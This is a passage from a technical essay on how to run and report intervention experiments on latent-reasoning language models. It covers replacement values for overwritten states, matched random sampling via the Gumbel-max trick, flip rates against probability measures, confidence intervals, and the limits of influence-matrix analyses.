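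The figures better fit another interpretation, that the particular content of these vectors matters little and that zeros break the model. A random vector keeps the length of the original state but almost nothing else. In the 4,096 dimensions of Qwen3-8B, the cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 perpendicular. Random vectors lowered the score by 9.5 points, compared with 66.7 for zeros. If the answer depended on the specific hidden state, both replacements should have done about the same damage.

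Even the 9.5 points may overstate the role of the content. SWITCH writes well over a thousand words and symbols per problem, and a small disturbance early on can change the written reasoning that follows. Since the subset contains only correct answers, such a change can lower the score but not raise it.

The content of the latent states may still matter. The model might discard random vectors and redo the lost work in words, so it could need that content in normal use and still perform well when noise replaces it. States taken from the same latent step in other problems would help test this, because the model should have no easy way of distinguishing them from the original states. If content matters, they should reduce performance far more than random vectors do; otherwise, the effect should be about the same. Replacing the state with the mean for that step would provide a separate check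 on the zeros. If the mean reduces performance only slightly, zeros are breaking the model.

Both checks would need the full 500 problems, several random draws, and a control with very slight noise. The control would measure how many correct answers this model loses whenever its written reasoning changes at all.

### When an unfamiliar vector is harmless, and how to get closer to normal ones

Researchers can't avoid unfamiliar vectors altogether. Grant and colleagues examined three common intervention methods in language models with seven or eight billion parameters. They compared the resulting states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one cloud must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the corresponding distance between natural states. They stress that this alone doesn't make the methods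 invalid.

A change $v$ to a state is harmless to a later computation $\psi$ if it never affects the result:

$$\psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X$$

where $X$ is the set of states under consideration. In the small network above, adding 4 to the third number of any normal state produces a vector the network has never met. It also changes nothing, because the third number only enters $u_3$ with a minus sign and $u_3$ is already zero. So the new state is far from normal but harmless.

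Whether a change is harmless depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. A vector that leaves every answer unchanged is harmless to a claim about answers, but it could still alter the intermediate latent states and so undermine a claim about how the model reached those answers. A change could also be harmless for only some questions. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far altered states depart from natural ones and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

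They also propose an approximate test for harmlessness. It fits a flat surface through the natural states nearest to the replacement value and finds the point on it closest to the replacement. The gap between the replacement and this point is $v$, the part that looks unnatural. The test then adds $v$ to many other natural states and checks whether the outputs change.

An experimenter could apply this test to zeros at the third latent step. Adding the gap to ordinary third states leaves the differences between those states unchanged. If it still flips many answers, part of the flip rate for zeros probably comes from unfamiliarity. The test can miss effects that appear only in contexts the experimenter didn't try.

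To reduce the problem at its source, Grant and colleagues train the intervention itself to produce more natural states. They work with a method that learns which directions in a state carry a given variable and swaps only those. Their extra training term pulls the altered state $\hat{h}$ towards $h_{CL}$, an average of natural states that have the intended values:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat{h} \cdot h_{CL}}{\lVert \hat{h} \rVert\, \lVert h_{CL} \rVert}$$

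In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this term brought the altered states closer to natural ones without lowering the intervention's accuracy. In an artificial classification task, a modified version of the term, used alone, gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007 along the relevant directions, compared with 0.032 for the usual training objective, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Grant and colleagues caution that staying close to natural states lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

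Overwriting a whole latent state with a fixed vector involves no training, so this term doesn't apply. The target $h_{CL}$ is still useful as a replacement value. Cywinski and colleagues did something similar when they averaged latent states from problems with the same intermediate result. An average of valid states can fail, as it does in the small network, so a single state from one such problem is a good check on the average.

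### A rule for choosing and reporting

The main replacement values should be states from other questions, taken at the same step, with several donors for each question. Step means and noise of matched length should be run alongside them. Zeros are worth including for comparison with earlier work, but results from zeros shouldn't be the only evidence for a conclusion.

How to read the result depends on which values change the answer:

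- If donor states, means and noise all change many answers, the later steps probably need something specific in the original state.
- If only zeros do, the finding is that the model handles zeros badly.
- If donor states change many answers and means change few, the model may be able to do without the information in the state but still be misled by wrong information.
- If means or noise change many answers and donor states change few, the replacement is probably breaking the computation, or the state carries something that most questions share.

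A report should give the result for every value the experimenter tried, as counts as well as percentages. It should also say where the experimenter inserted the new vector and whether the overwrite replaced one state or all of them. For means, the report should describe the questions used to compute them, and for noise, it should give the scale and the number of draws. For each value, it should also give the vector's length and its distance to the nearest natural state at that step, alongside the same two figures for natural states.

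## Matching the randomness between the two runs

Most published overwrite tests need no matching, because nothing in them is random. A Coconut or CODI model normally computes its latent states deterministically. If it then uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, it gives the same answer every time. The two runs should still use the same hardware and batch size, since rounding differences can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. Li and colleagues used deterministic runs whenever possible. Otherwise they controlled the randomness, for example with fixed seeds, and avoided sampling by using teacher-forced scoring, which measures the probability the model assigns to a given answer.

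The baseline and intervened runs can differ by chance when a model samples its text, adds noise to its latent states or starts from a random state, as the recurrent-depth model of Geiping and colleagues does. For random starting states and added noise, the experimenter can save the random vector from the baseline run and reuse it in the intervened run. Sampled text is harder to match because the overwrite changes the probabilities the model samples from, and it isn't obvious what "the same random choice" means for two different sets of probabilities.

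### The noise floor

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The model gives A with probability 0.6 before the overwrite and 0.5 after it. If the two runs use independent draws, they disagree with probability

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.50$$

A flip rate of 50% looks like a large effect. But two untouched runs with independent draws also disagree often:

$$0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$$

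This 48% is the noise floor, the flip rate that chance produces without any overwrite.

To share the randomness, the experimenter draws one number $u$ between 0 and 1 and uses it in both runs. Each run answers A if $u$ is below its probability of A. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the answers differ only when $u$ falls between them, which happens 10% of the time.

Subtracting the noise floor from the independent flip rate would give 2%, not 10%. The result can even be negative. If the overwrite raised the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.8, independent runs would disagree 44% of the time, less often than two untouched runs, which would disagree 48% of the time. With a shared draw, the overwrite would change 20% of the answers.

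### Recording the noise and replaying it

The Gumbel-max trick extends this to any number of options. A language model gives each token $v$ a score $\ell_v$, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. To sample a token, the software can draw a separate number $u_v$ between 0 and 1 for each token, convert it into noise, and choose the token with the highest total:

$$g_v = -\log(-\log u_v), \qquad y = \arg\max_v\,(\ell_v + g_v)$$

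The noise $g_v$ follows a Gumbel distribution, so the model picks each token with exactly the probability it assigns to that token. The noise doesn't depend on the logits, so the experimenter can record it in the baseline run and add it to the changed logits in the intervened run.

In the following example, the overwrite changes the probabilities of three answers from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The logits are the logarithms of these probabilities.

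| Answer | Recorded noise | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | −0.59 | −1.10 |
| B | 0.40 | −0.80 | −0.29 |
| C | −0.20 | −1.81 | −1.81 |

A has the highest total before the overwrite and B has the highest after it, so the answer changes. If the noise for A had been 1.5, A would have had the highest total both times, and the answer would have stayed the same.

Recording all the noise requires storing one number per vocabulary entry for every token. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) instead save the state of the random-number generator at each token and regenerate the noise when they need it. In PyTorch, this state takes 16 integers. They replaced one token in answers to 2,000 prompts and had two eight-billion-parameter models rewrite the rest. The new text stayed closer to the original with replayed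 noise than with fresh noise.

However, the text can still change a lot when the noise is replayed. In a story about a Captain Lyra, changing her name to Maeve left the next two sentences almost intact but turned the sad ending into a happy one. Because the noise was the same, the difference comes from the name, even though the name seems irrelevant to the plot.

### Inferring the noise behind existing text

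Sometimes the experimenter has a text but no record of the noise. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, showed how to draw noise that would have produced it. For each token of the text:

1. Draw the total for the token that appears, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log \sum_v \exp(\ell_v)$.
2. Draw the total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's own logit and cut off at the first total, so that no other token can win.
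3. Subtract each token's logit from its total. The remainder is its noise.

The text places no constraint on noise beyond its last token, so a longer continuation uses fresh draws.

Many sets of noise could have produced the same text, and the procedure picks one at random rather than recovering the noise that occurred. One replay is therefore a single sample of the possible alternatives, and the experimenter needs several replays to see how much they vary.

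*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of this method to produce improved versions of student essays. It multiplies the inferred noise by an adjustable factor, and higher values keep the new essay closer to the student's. In an overwrite test this factor has to stay at 1, because any other value changes how likely the model is to pick each token.

Ravfogel and colleagues used their method to look for side effects of common interventions. They had GPT2-XL and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model continue the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens. They then inferred the noise and replayed it on altered versions of the models. One intervention, MEMIT, edits the weights to change a single fact, such as the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome. Other interventions steered the model's hidden states towards honesty or a different gender,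 or trained the model to follow instructions.

The sentences were mostly unrelated to these changes, so a precise intervention should have left most of them unchanged. MEMIT changed them least, with an edit distance of 10–15% between the original and new text. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that even interventions designed to be minimal have considerable side effects. They also tested 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. The edited model moved it to Rome in 54.6% of them and left it in Paris in the rest. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the founding date changed from 1308 to 1108 and the founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian.

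Fresh sampling noise can't explain these differences, but the edit distance probably exaggerates how much the interventions disturbed the model. One changed token alters the input for every later token. The method also matches noise by position, so one extra word early on gives each later word the noise originally drawn for the word after it. Both effects would also occur in an overwrite test on a latent model that samples long stretches of text.

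### Why reusing the seed can fail

A random-number generator produces a fixed sequence from a seed, and each draw takes the next number. Two runs with the same seed get the same sequence but may use the same number for different purposes. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in disease models. Once one simulation uses a number that the other doesn't, every later draw can differ.

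*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a simulated placebo vaccine that has no effect, though the program still makes a random draw to check whether it protected each recipient. That extra draw shifts all later ones, so people recover at different times and infect different contacts, and the placebo seems to have changed the epidemic.

Whether a shared seed works for a language model depends on where in the answer the runs start. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) could use one seed in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* because they compared different models on the same prompts, and all the models began at the first token of the answer. They note that PyTorch's default sampler implements the Gumbel-max trick. Chatzi and colleagues restart generation partway through an answer. The original run had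 already used random draws on the earlier tokens, so restarting with the same seed would give the remaining tokens different noise from the original run.

An overwrite test can go wrong in several similar ways:

- The model adds noise to every latent state, but the code skips this at the overwritten step. The fourth state then gets the noise that belonged to the third.
- The replacement value is itself random, and the code draws it from the generator that the model uses. Every later draw shifts.
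- The intervened run reuses the baseline cache and starts at step $t$, but its generator starts from the beginning.
- One generator serves the whole test set. If the overwrite makes the first answer longer, the second question starts at a different point in the sequence.

Buffalo and colleagues solve this by computing each random number from the seed $s$ and a label for the event that uses it:

$$U_e = g(s, \text{event label}_e)$$

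For a latent model, the label could combine the question number, the latent step and the purpose of the draw. Random replacement values would have their own label. This works well for Coconut and CODI, where step four in one run corresponds to step four in the other. It works less well for text, because the fortieth tokens of two different answers may be unrelated.

A placebo run can reveal misaligned random draws. When the test replaces a state with a random vector, a better placebo draws the vector, discards it and writes the original state back. If the output then differs from the baseline, the draws are out of step. Writing the original state back without drawing a vector would miss any misalignment caused by the extra draw. Buffalo and colleagues caution that identical outputs don't prove the draws are aligned.

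Misaligned draws make it meaningless to compare one run with its partner, but they don't bias averages. Each run is still a valid sample from its own model, so the averages over many baseline runs and over many intervened runs are both correct.

### Matching does not fix a unique counterfactual

Even with aligned draws, the flip rate can depend on how the software turns random numbers into answers. Take the three answers again, with probabilities changing from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). A sampler can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into three pieces with these lengths, draw one number $u$, and return the answer whose piece contains it.

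If the pieces come in the order A, B, C, the boundary between A and B moves from 0.5 to 0.3, and the boundary between B and C stays at 0.8. The answer changes only when $u$ lies between 0.3 and 0.5, which happens 20% of the time. In the order A, C, B, both boundaries move. The answer changes from A to C when $u$ lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and from C to B when $u$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, so it changes 40% of the time.

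Both orders give every answer the right probability before and after the overwrite, but they can give different answers in individual runs. For $u = 0.4$, both give A at baseline, but after the overwrite one gives B and the other gives C. Even unlimited sampling from the two sets of probabilities could not show which order is right.

The Gumbel-max trick gives another figure. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, derived the probability that both runs give answer $i$ when its probability changes from $p_i$ to $q_i$:

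$$P(\text{both } i) = \frac{1}{\sum_k \max(p_k/p_i,\; q_k/q_i)}$$

The sum runs over all answers $k$, including $i$. For A, B and C this gives 0.300, 0.300 and 0.167, so the runs disagree 23.3% of the time.

| How the two runs draw their answers | Answers that change |
|---|---|
| One shared number, order A, B, C | 20% |
| Shared Gumbel noise | 23.3% |
| One shared number, order A, C, B | 40% |
| Independent draws | 66% |

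A sampler designed for the purpose could make the runs disagree every time while keeping all the probabilities correct.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed an assumption for choosing between such mechanisms. Their example has four outcomes, whose probabilities change from (0.25, 0.25, 0.30, 0.20) to (0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.50). With the pieces in numerical order, every run that gave outcome 2 now gives outcome 3, although outcome 2 is as likely as before and outcome 3 has become less likely. To exclude this, they require counterfactual stability. If a run gave outcome $i$, it may change to $j$ only if

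$$\frac{q_j}{p_j} > \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

In words, the new outcome's probability must have grown by a larger factor than the old one's. Oberst and Sontag adopted the Gumbel-max trick because it always meets this condition. They left open whether any other mechanism also does.

*Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) shows that other mechanisms also satisfy counterfactual stability, so assuming it doesn't single out the Gumbel version. The paper also argues that the condition can allow results it seems designed to prevent. In its example, a treatment changes the probabilities of a bad, better and best outcome from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Suppose a patient had the "better" outcome without treatment, and doctors know the treatment never makes anyone worse. Counterfactual stability still allows the patient to have had the bad outcome with treatment,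 because the probability of "better" fell and the probability of "bad" didn't.

The A, B, C example has the same weakness. Both orders satisfy the condition for that change in probabilities, so the condition still allows flip rates from 20% to 40%. Without it, the rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

Haugh and Singal prefer to compute the lowest and highest values that any permitted mechanism could give. These ranges are often too wide to be useful unless the researcher adds assumptions, as *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) does. Lorberbom and colleagues instead choose the mechanism that best serves a stated purpose, such as estimating an effect with as little variance as possible. They prove that the Gumbel version produces the fewest possible changes when there are two options, but not always when there are more. No single mechanism produces the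 fewest possible changes for every pair of distributions over three options.

Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel version on other grounds. If a sampler adds independent noise from the same distribution to every logit and picks the highest total, only Gumbel noise reproduces the model's probabilities when there are more than two options. This is a good reason to use the Gumbel version as the default, but it assumes that the sampler adds noise to the logits, which a sampler that divides an interval does not do.

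Unlike a patient, a language model has a sampler that is a known piece of code, so we can determine what a particular program would have produced with the same random numbers. But the sampler isn't part of the trained weights, and the same weights could be run with a different one, so a claim about a single sampled run should name the sampler.

### Which claims each method supports

An interventional claim is about probabilities, for example that overwriting the third state lowers the probability of answer A from 0.6 to 0.5. Many fresh samples from each condition are enough to support it, and any sampler that gives the right probabilities will do. A counterfactual claim is about a particular run, for example that this run answered A but would have answered B if the third state had been overwritten. Supporting that claim requires a matched pair of runs and an assumption about how the sampler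 uses its noise.

Matching can also help with interventional claims, because it makes the estimate more precise without changing its expected value. In the two-answer example, the difference between the paired runs (counting A as 1 and B as 0) has a variance of 0.49 with independent draws and 0.09 with shared ones. Estimating the 10-point effect with a standard error of 2 points therefore takes 1,225 independent pairs but only 225 matched ones. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that matching reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75% when they compared similar language models on multiple-choice questions, but made almost no difference when the models were very different. Matching should therefore help most when the overwrite leaves most probabilities nearly unchanged.

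The flip rate, by contrast, depends on how the runs are paired even with unlimited samples. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found the same problem with win rates, which measure how often a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. They ranked the same six models both ways. With independent draws, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed version of it tied for first place. With shared noise, the uncompressed model alone came first.

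For greedy runs, none of this affects the flip rate. For sampled runs, an experimenter should report the change in each answer's probability and give a matched flip rate only together with the sampler. The probabilities also determine the lowest flip rate that any pairing could produce on a question:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |q_i - p_i|$$

This is 10% in the two-answer example and 20% in the three-answer one. The experimenter should compute it for each question before averaging, because otherwise an overwrite that favours A on some questions and B on others could seem to have no effect. With only a few samples per question, the estimate is too high because chance differences count as changes. Making the same comparison between two independent sets of baseline samples shows roughly how large this error is.

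## Measuring the effect on the answer and on later steps

The simplest way to summarize the pairs of runs is to count the final answers that changed. For an overwrite at step $t$, Li and colleagues define the flip rate as

$$\mathrm{Flip}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\tilde{y}_i^{(t)} \neq y_i\big]$$

where $y_i$ is the baseline answer to question $i$ and $\tilde{y}_i^{(t)}$ is the answer after the overwrite. The bracket counts as 1 if the two answers differ and as 0 if they match.

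### What a flip counts

This formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the flip rate combines changes from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from one wrong answer to another.

Suppose a model gets 528 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions right, and an overwrite changes 132 answers. Of these, 50 go from right to wrong, 30 go from wrong to right, and 52 go from one wrong number to another. The flip rate, or share of answers that change, is 10%, but accuracy falls by only 1.5 percentage points. If all 132 answers had gone from right to wrong, the flip rate would be the same, but accuracy would have fallen by 10 points.

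Changes from one wrong answer to another are probably common on GSM8K, because the answer can be any number and a small model such as GPT-2 gets most questions wrong even at baseline. They can't occur on StrategyQA, because each yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

Accuracy loss has a different weakness, because gains on some questions cancel out losses on others. Aswal and colleagues removed all the latent states from several GPT-2 models and measured accuracy again. On GSM8K, a Coconut model fell from 35.7% to 7.7% and a CODI model from 41.8% to 25.6%. But a Coconut variant whose training sometimes jumped to other stages of the schedule improved from 30.8% to 39.1%.

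A gain of 8.3 points means that at least 8.3% of the answers changed. This model did better without its latent states, but the flip rate alone would have suggested that it relied on them. It may have done better because the jumps gave it continued practice at writing out its reasoning, which it could then do when the latent states were missing. Its 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of a GPT-2 model trained only on written reasoning.

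When the replacement value comes from another question (the donor), the experimenter can count how often the answer becomes the donor's, as well as how often it changes. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports both counts for a CODI model. The test paired questions with the same last input but different intermediate results, then copied the model's hidden states at one latent position from the donor's run into the other question's run. At the first latent position, 97.5% of answers changed and 80.1% became the donor's. The other 17.4% changed to something else, which shows that the swap disrupted the model but not that it passed on the donor's intermediate result.

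A report should therefore give the number of flips of each kind and, for donor states, how many flips match the donor's answer. These counts need no extra runs.

### Probability margins and KL divergence

A flip also doesn't measure how far the model's probabilities moved. A small shift can flip a nearly tied answer, and a confident answer can stay the same even after a large shift.

The log-probability margin measures how far an answer is ahead of its strongest competitor:

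$$m = \log p(y) - \log p(y')$$

where $y$ is the baseline answer and $y'$ is the most probable alternative. The answer flips when the margin falls below zero.

Another measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole distribution before the overwrite, $p$, with the one after it, $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are equal and becomes large when $q$ gives little probability to something $p$ considered likely.

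The table compares the measures on a question with two possible answers, using natural logarithms.

| Probability of the baseline answer | Flip? | Change in margin | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.55 | No | −2.74 | 0.41 |
| 0.51 → 0.49 | Yes | −0.08 | 0.0008 |
| 0.55 → 0.95 | No | +2.74 | 0.69 |

Only the smallest change flips the answer. KL divergence identifies the two large changes but not their direction, and here it is higher for the overwrite that made the model more confident. The margin shows both direction and size. On open-ended questions, however, the experimenter has to choose the competing answer because there is no fixed list of options.

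In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reported both flips and the change in the log-probability of a target answer for Coconut and CODI models of three to eight billion parameters. Removing all the latent states changed 10.7% of answers and lowered the log-probability by 0.15, multiplying the probability by about 0.86. Nudging one early state in a direction that favoured the correct answer changed 24.1% of answers and raised the log-probability by 1.02, multiplying the probability by about 2.8. Judged by flips alone, the nudge looks more damaging than the removal, even though it made the target answer more likely.

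They also transplanted a whole sequence of latent states from one question into another and called the result "plan transfer". But the transplant changed only 2.5% of answers. Even if all of those changed to the answer of the question the states came from, this is weak evidence that the states carry a plan the model follows.

For answers of several tokens, Li and colleagues use teacher forcing. They supply the correct answer one token at a time, compute the KL divergence between the two runs' predictions at each token, and average over the tokens. This avoids sampling noise, but when the model would have written something else, such as on a question it gets wrong at baseline, the later predictions are conditioned on text it wouldn't have produced.

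The wording before the answer can also change the measured effect. Li and colleagues place "###" before the answer for Coconut and "The answer is" for CODI. If the average includes these fixed words, which the model can predict regardless of changes to its latent states, the longer phrase lowers the measured effect more. A divergence of 1 on a one-token answer averages to 0.5 with one unaffected fixed token and 0.25 with three. Aswal and colleagues avoid this by starting their average after the fixed words.

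The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) swapped hidden units between inputs in a digit-recognition network and in a simplified version of it, then measured how well the two networks agreed. When each unit had at most a 20% chance of being swapped, three measures gave similar results, between 0.94 and 0.99. At 50%, agreement was 0.674 as measured by matching answers and 0.578 as measured by a capped KL divergence, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Overwriting a whole latent state with zeros is also a strong intervention, so the measures may differ there too.

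### How precisely a test set measures the flip rate

If the questions are a random sample of the problems of interest, the 95% margin of error for a flip rate $f$ is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{N}}$$

For a flip rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is ±1.6 points on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, ±1.7 on CommonsenseQA's 1,221 and ±3.9 on StrategyQA's 229. A measured rate of 10% on StrategyQA is therefore compatible with a true rate of 7% or 13%.

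These intervals account only for variation in which questions were sampled. A model retrained with a different seed might distribute the computation differently across its steps, and testing more questions on the original model would not reveal this.

Comparisons between steps can be more precise because every step is tested on the same questions. Suppose overwriting the third state changes 185 answers on GSM8K and overwriting the fourth changes 158, a difference of 2.0 points. Treating these as separate samples gives a margin of ±2.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Now suppose 130 answers change in both tests, 55 change only when the third state is overwritten, and 28 change only when the fourth is. The 130 shared changes cancel out, and the margin for the difference shrinks to ±1.3 points. McNemar's test, which Aswal and colleagues use for their paired comparisons, uses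 only the answers that change in one test but not the other, here the 55 and the 28.

Picking the most sensitive of six steps after seeing the results requires wider intervals, because the highest of six measurements is more likely to be high by chance than a single measurement. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of steps tested. For a flip rate of 10% on GSM8K, this widens the interval from ±1.6 to ±2.2 percentage points.

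Stopping early causes a similar problem. An experimenter working with an expensive model might check the flip rate every hundred questions and stop once it looks clear. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't allow for this, because every check is another chance to be misled. Asiaee proposes intervals that remain valid however often the experimenter looks. In the simplest version, the margin after $n$ questions is

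$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted error rate, such as 0.05. The values $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$ over all possible stopping points, so the total risk stays within the limit.

With 1,319 questions, this gives ±8.4 points, which is about five times the ordinary margin and too wide to be useful for most flip rates. In a second version, an imaginary gambler bets against each candidate flip rate, and the method rules that rate out once the gambler's stake has grown twentyfold. These intervals shrink faster when the results vary little. In Asiaee's tests on GPT-2, which measured how much of the model's normal behaviour a set of 13 attention heads could restore, the betting version needed 102 runs to confirm a score of at least 0.90, compared with 1,875 for the simpler version.

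The ordinary interval is enough for tests on a complete, fixed question set, like those of Li and colleagues. The anytime-valid version is useful when the experimenter wants to stop early, especially if the flip rate is close to zero or one.

### Flip rates on arithmetic and commonsense questions

When Li and colleagues overwrote one latent state at a time with zeros, several models had flip rates of around 0.1 to 0.2 or higher on GSM8K. On CommonsenseQA, the rates mostly stayed below 0.1. The rates also varied from step to step within a model, and several models were most sensitive somewhere in the middle of the sequence.

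Coconut models generally had higher flip rates than CODI models built on the same base model, especially on GSM8K. Flip rates were lower with stronger base models but still varied from step to step.

The best supported of these results is that the effect varies across steps. This result comes from comparing overwrites within one model on the same questions, so neither the answer format nor the model's overall accuracy can explain it. The pattern also held for other replacement values in the one model where Li and colleagues tried them. However, some steps may just be more sensitive to unfamiliar vectors.

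The gap between arithmetic and commonsense questions is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues conclude that arithmetic depends more sensitively on latent computation. They may be right, but the answer format could also contribute, because CommonsenseQA offers five options while GSM8K requires the model to produce a number. A slight disturbance can turn an answer of 360 into 350, while a similar disturbance on a multiple-choice question may still leave the same option on top. Testing the same model on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K would help separate the effect of the task from the effect of the format.

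Similarly, a stronger model's answer may flip less often because the model is right more often and by a wider margin. Overwriting a step could lower the answer's probability as much as in the weaker model without changing the answer. Measuring margins would distinguish this from a real reduction in the model's dependence on its latent states.

### An answer can be readable before the later steps cease to matter

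Li and colleagues also stopped the latent phase early. For each question, they let the model take $k$ latent steps, had it answer immediately, and recorded the first $k$ at which the answer was correct. They plotted $S(k)$, the share of questions the model answered correctly at step $k$ or earlier.

On CommonsenseQA, the curve rose quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off. On GSM8K, it often kept rising until the sixth step. With stronger base models, the curve usually started higher and levelled off sooner, but its shape didn't depend consistently on whether the model used Coconut or CODI.

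$S(k)$ can't fall, because a question counts as solved from its first correct answer even if the model gets it wrong at every later step. This also rewards repeated guessing. A model that guessed independently among five options at each step would have

$$S(k) = 1 - 0.8^k$$

which is 20% after one step, 49% after three and 74% after six. The curve rises quickly and then flattens, much like the ones for CommonsenseQA, although the model has learned nothing. Real answers at successive steps are far from independent, so the actual inflation is probably smaller. Plotting the accuracy at each $k$ separately would remove it.

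Early stopping might also underestimate what a state contains. CODI always takes six latent steps in training, so it was never trained with a closing marker after two. A wrong answer at that point may mean that the model can't use the information yet, or that the early marker disrupted the model.

An answer can be readable after step two even though overwriting step four still changes it. This happens in a chain of six states if the first contains the answer, 24, each later state copies the one before it, and the model reads its answer from the last. Stopping after the first state gives 24. Overwriting the fourth state with zero in a full run gives 0, because the fifth and sixth states copy the zero. The fourth step is needed to pass the answer on, even though the answer was complete after the first.

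Li and colleagues suggest that later steps may stabilize an answer that is already available. A simpler possibility is the copying chain, in which later steps add nothing and can only do harm. An experimenter could tell these apart by checking how many of the questions that the model answers correctly after two steps it still answers correctly after six. If later steps stabilize the answer, its margin should also grow.

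### The influence matrix

Flip rates show whether a step affects the final answer but not how the effect gets there. To trace it, Li and colleagues combined the overwrite with early stopping. They overwrote the state at step $t$, recomputed the states up to a later step $s$, and then scored the correct answer there with teacher forcing. They compared the result with a baseline run stopped at the same step:

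$$W_{t,s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L_i} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(s)}_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid a_{i,<\ell}) \,\big\|\, p^{(s)}_{do(t)}(\cdot \mid a_{i,<\ell})\big)$$

Here $a_{i,<\ell}$ is the part of question $i$'s correct answer that comes before token $\ell$, and $L_i$ is the answer's length. Six latent steps give 15 pairs with $t < s$, so the matrix has 15 entries.

Li and colleagues drew the matrix as a graph with links from earlier steps to later ones. They dropped every link weaker than a tenth of the strongest, then kept only the strongest outgoing link from each step. For comparison, they trained models to write out their reasoning and divided the text into up to six steps.

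For written reasoning on GSM8K, most arrows ran from one step to the next, so the graph was close to a chain. For latent reasoning, many arrows skipped steps. Coconut's graphs often had arrows from early steps straight to the last one, and CODI's had them less often. Li and colleagues take this to mean that influence in latent reasoning often bypasses the intermediate steps.

They also calculated summary figures from the full matrix, after scaling its entries to add up to one. Locality, the share of influence between neighbouring steps, was at least 0.6 for every model that reasoned in writing and markedly lower for the latent models. Span, the average distance between linked steps weighted by influence, was larger for the latent models, as was the share of influence arriving at steps five and six. These figures don't depend on which arrows the graph leaves out, but like the graph, they are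 based on total effects, which include any influence that passes through the steps in between.

### A pure chain can produce the same long-range links

Take three states, each double the one before:

$$h_1 = 1, \qquad h_2 = 2h_1 = 2, \qquad h_3 = 2h_2 = 4$$

The first state, $h_1$, can affect the third only through the second. Setting $h_1$ to zero and recomputing makes both later states zero, which changes the second by 2 and the third by 4. If the graph keeps only the strongest outgoing link, it has an arrow from the first state to the third and none from the first to the second, which wrongly suggests that the first state affects the third directly.

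KL divergence doesn't remove the problem. If the readout at each step were a normal distribution with variance 1 centred on the state, the divergences would be 2 at the second state and 8 at the third.

In a linear system, the total effect of one variable on another is the strength of the direct link plus a contribution from every indirect path, found by multiplying the links along that path (*Learning Sparsest Linear Causal DAGs with Latent Confounders via Higher-Order Cumulants*, 2026). In the doubling chain, the direct link from the first state to the third is 0, and the path through the second contributes $2 \times 2 = 4$. When every link is greater than 1, extending a path increases its contribution.

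The summary figures have the same weakness. The table extends the example to six states and compares a chain that doubles at each step with one that halves. Influence here is the size of the change in each state.

| Measure | Doubling chain | Halving chain |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest link from the first state | To the sixth | To the second |
| Locality | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Span | 2.7 steps | 1.7 steps |
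| Influence arriving at steps five and six | 87% | 23% |

Both systems are pure chains with the same connections, but the doubling chain has the pattern Li and colleagues found in latent reasoning, while the halving chain looks more like written reasoning. If each state in the halving chain were 0.4 times the last instead of half, locality would rise to 0.62, above the lowest level for the written-reasoning models. We therefore can't use the matrix to tell a skip from a disturbance that grows along a chain.

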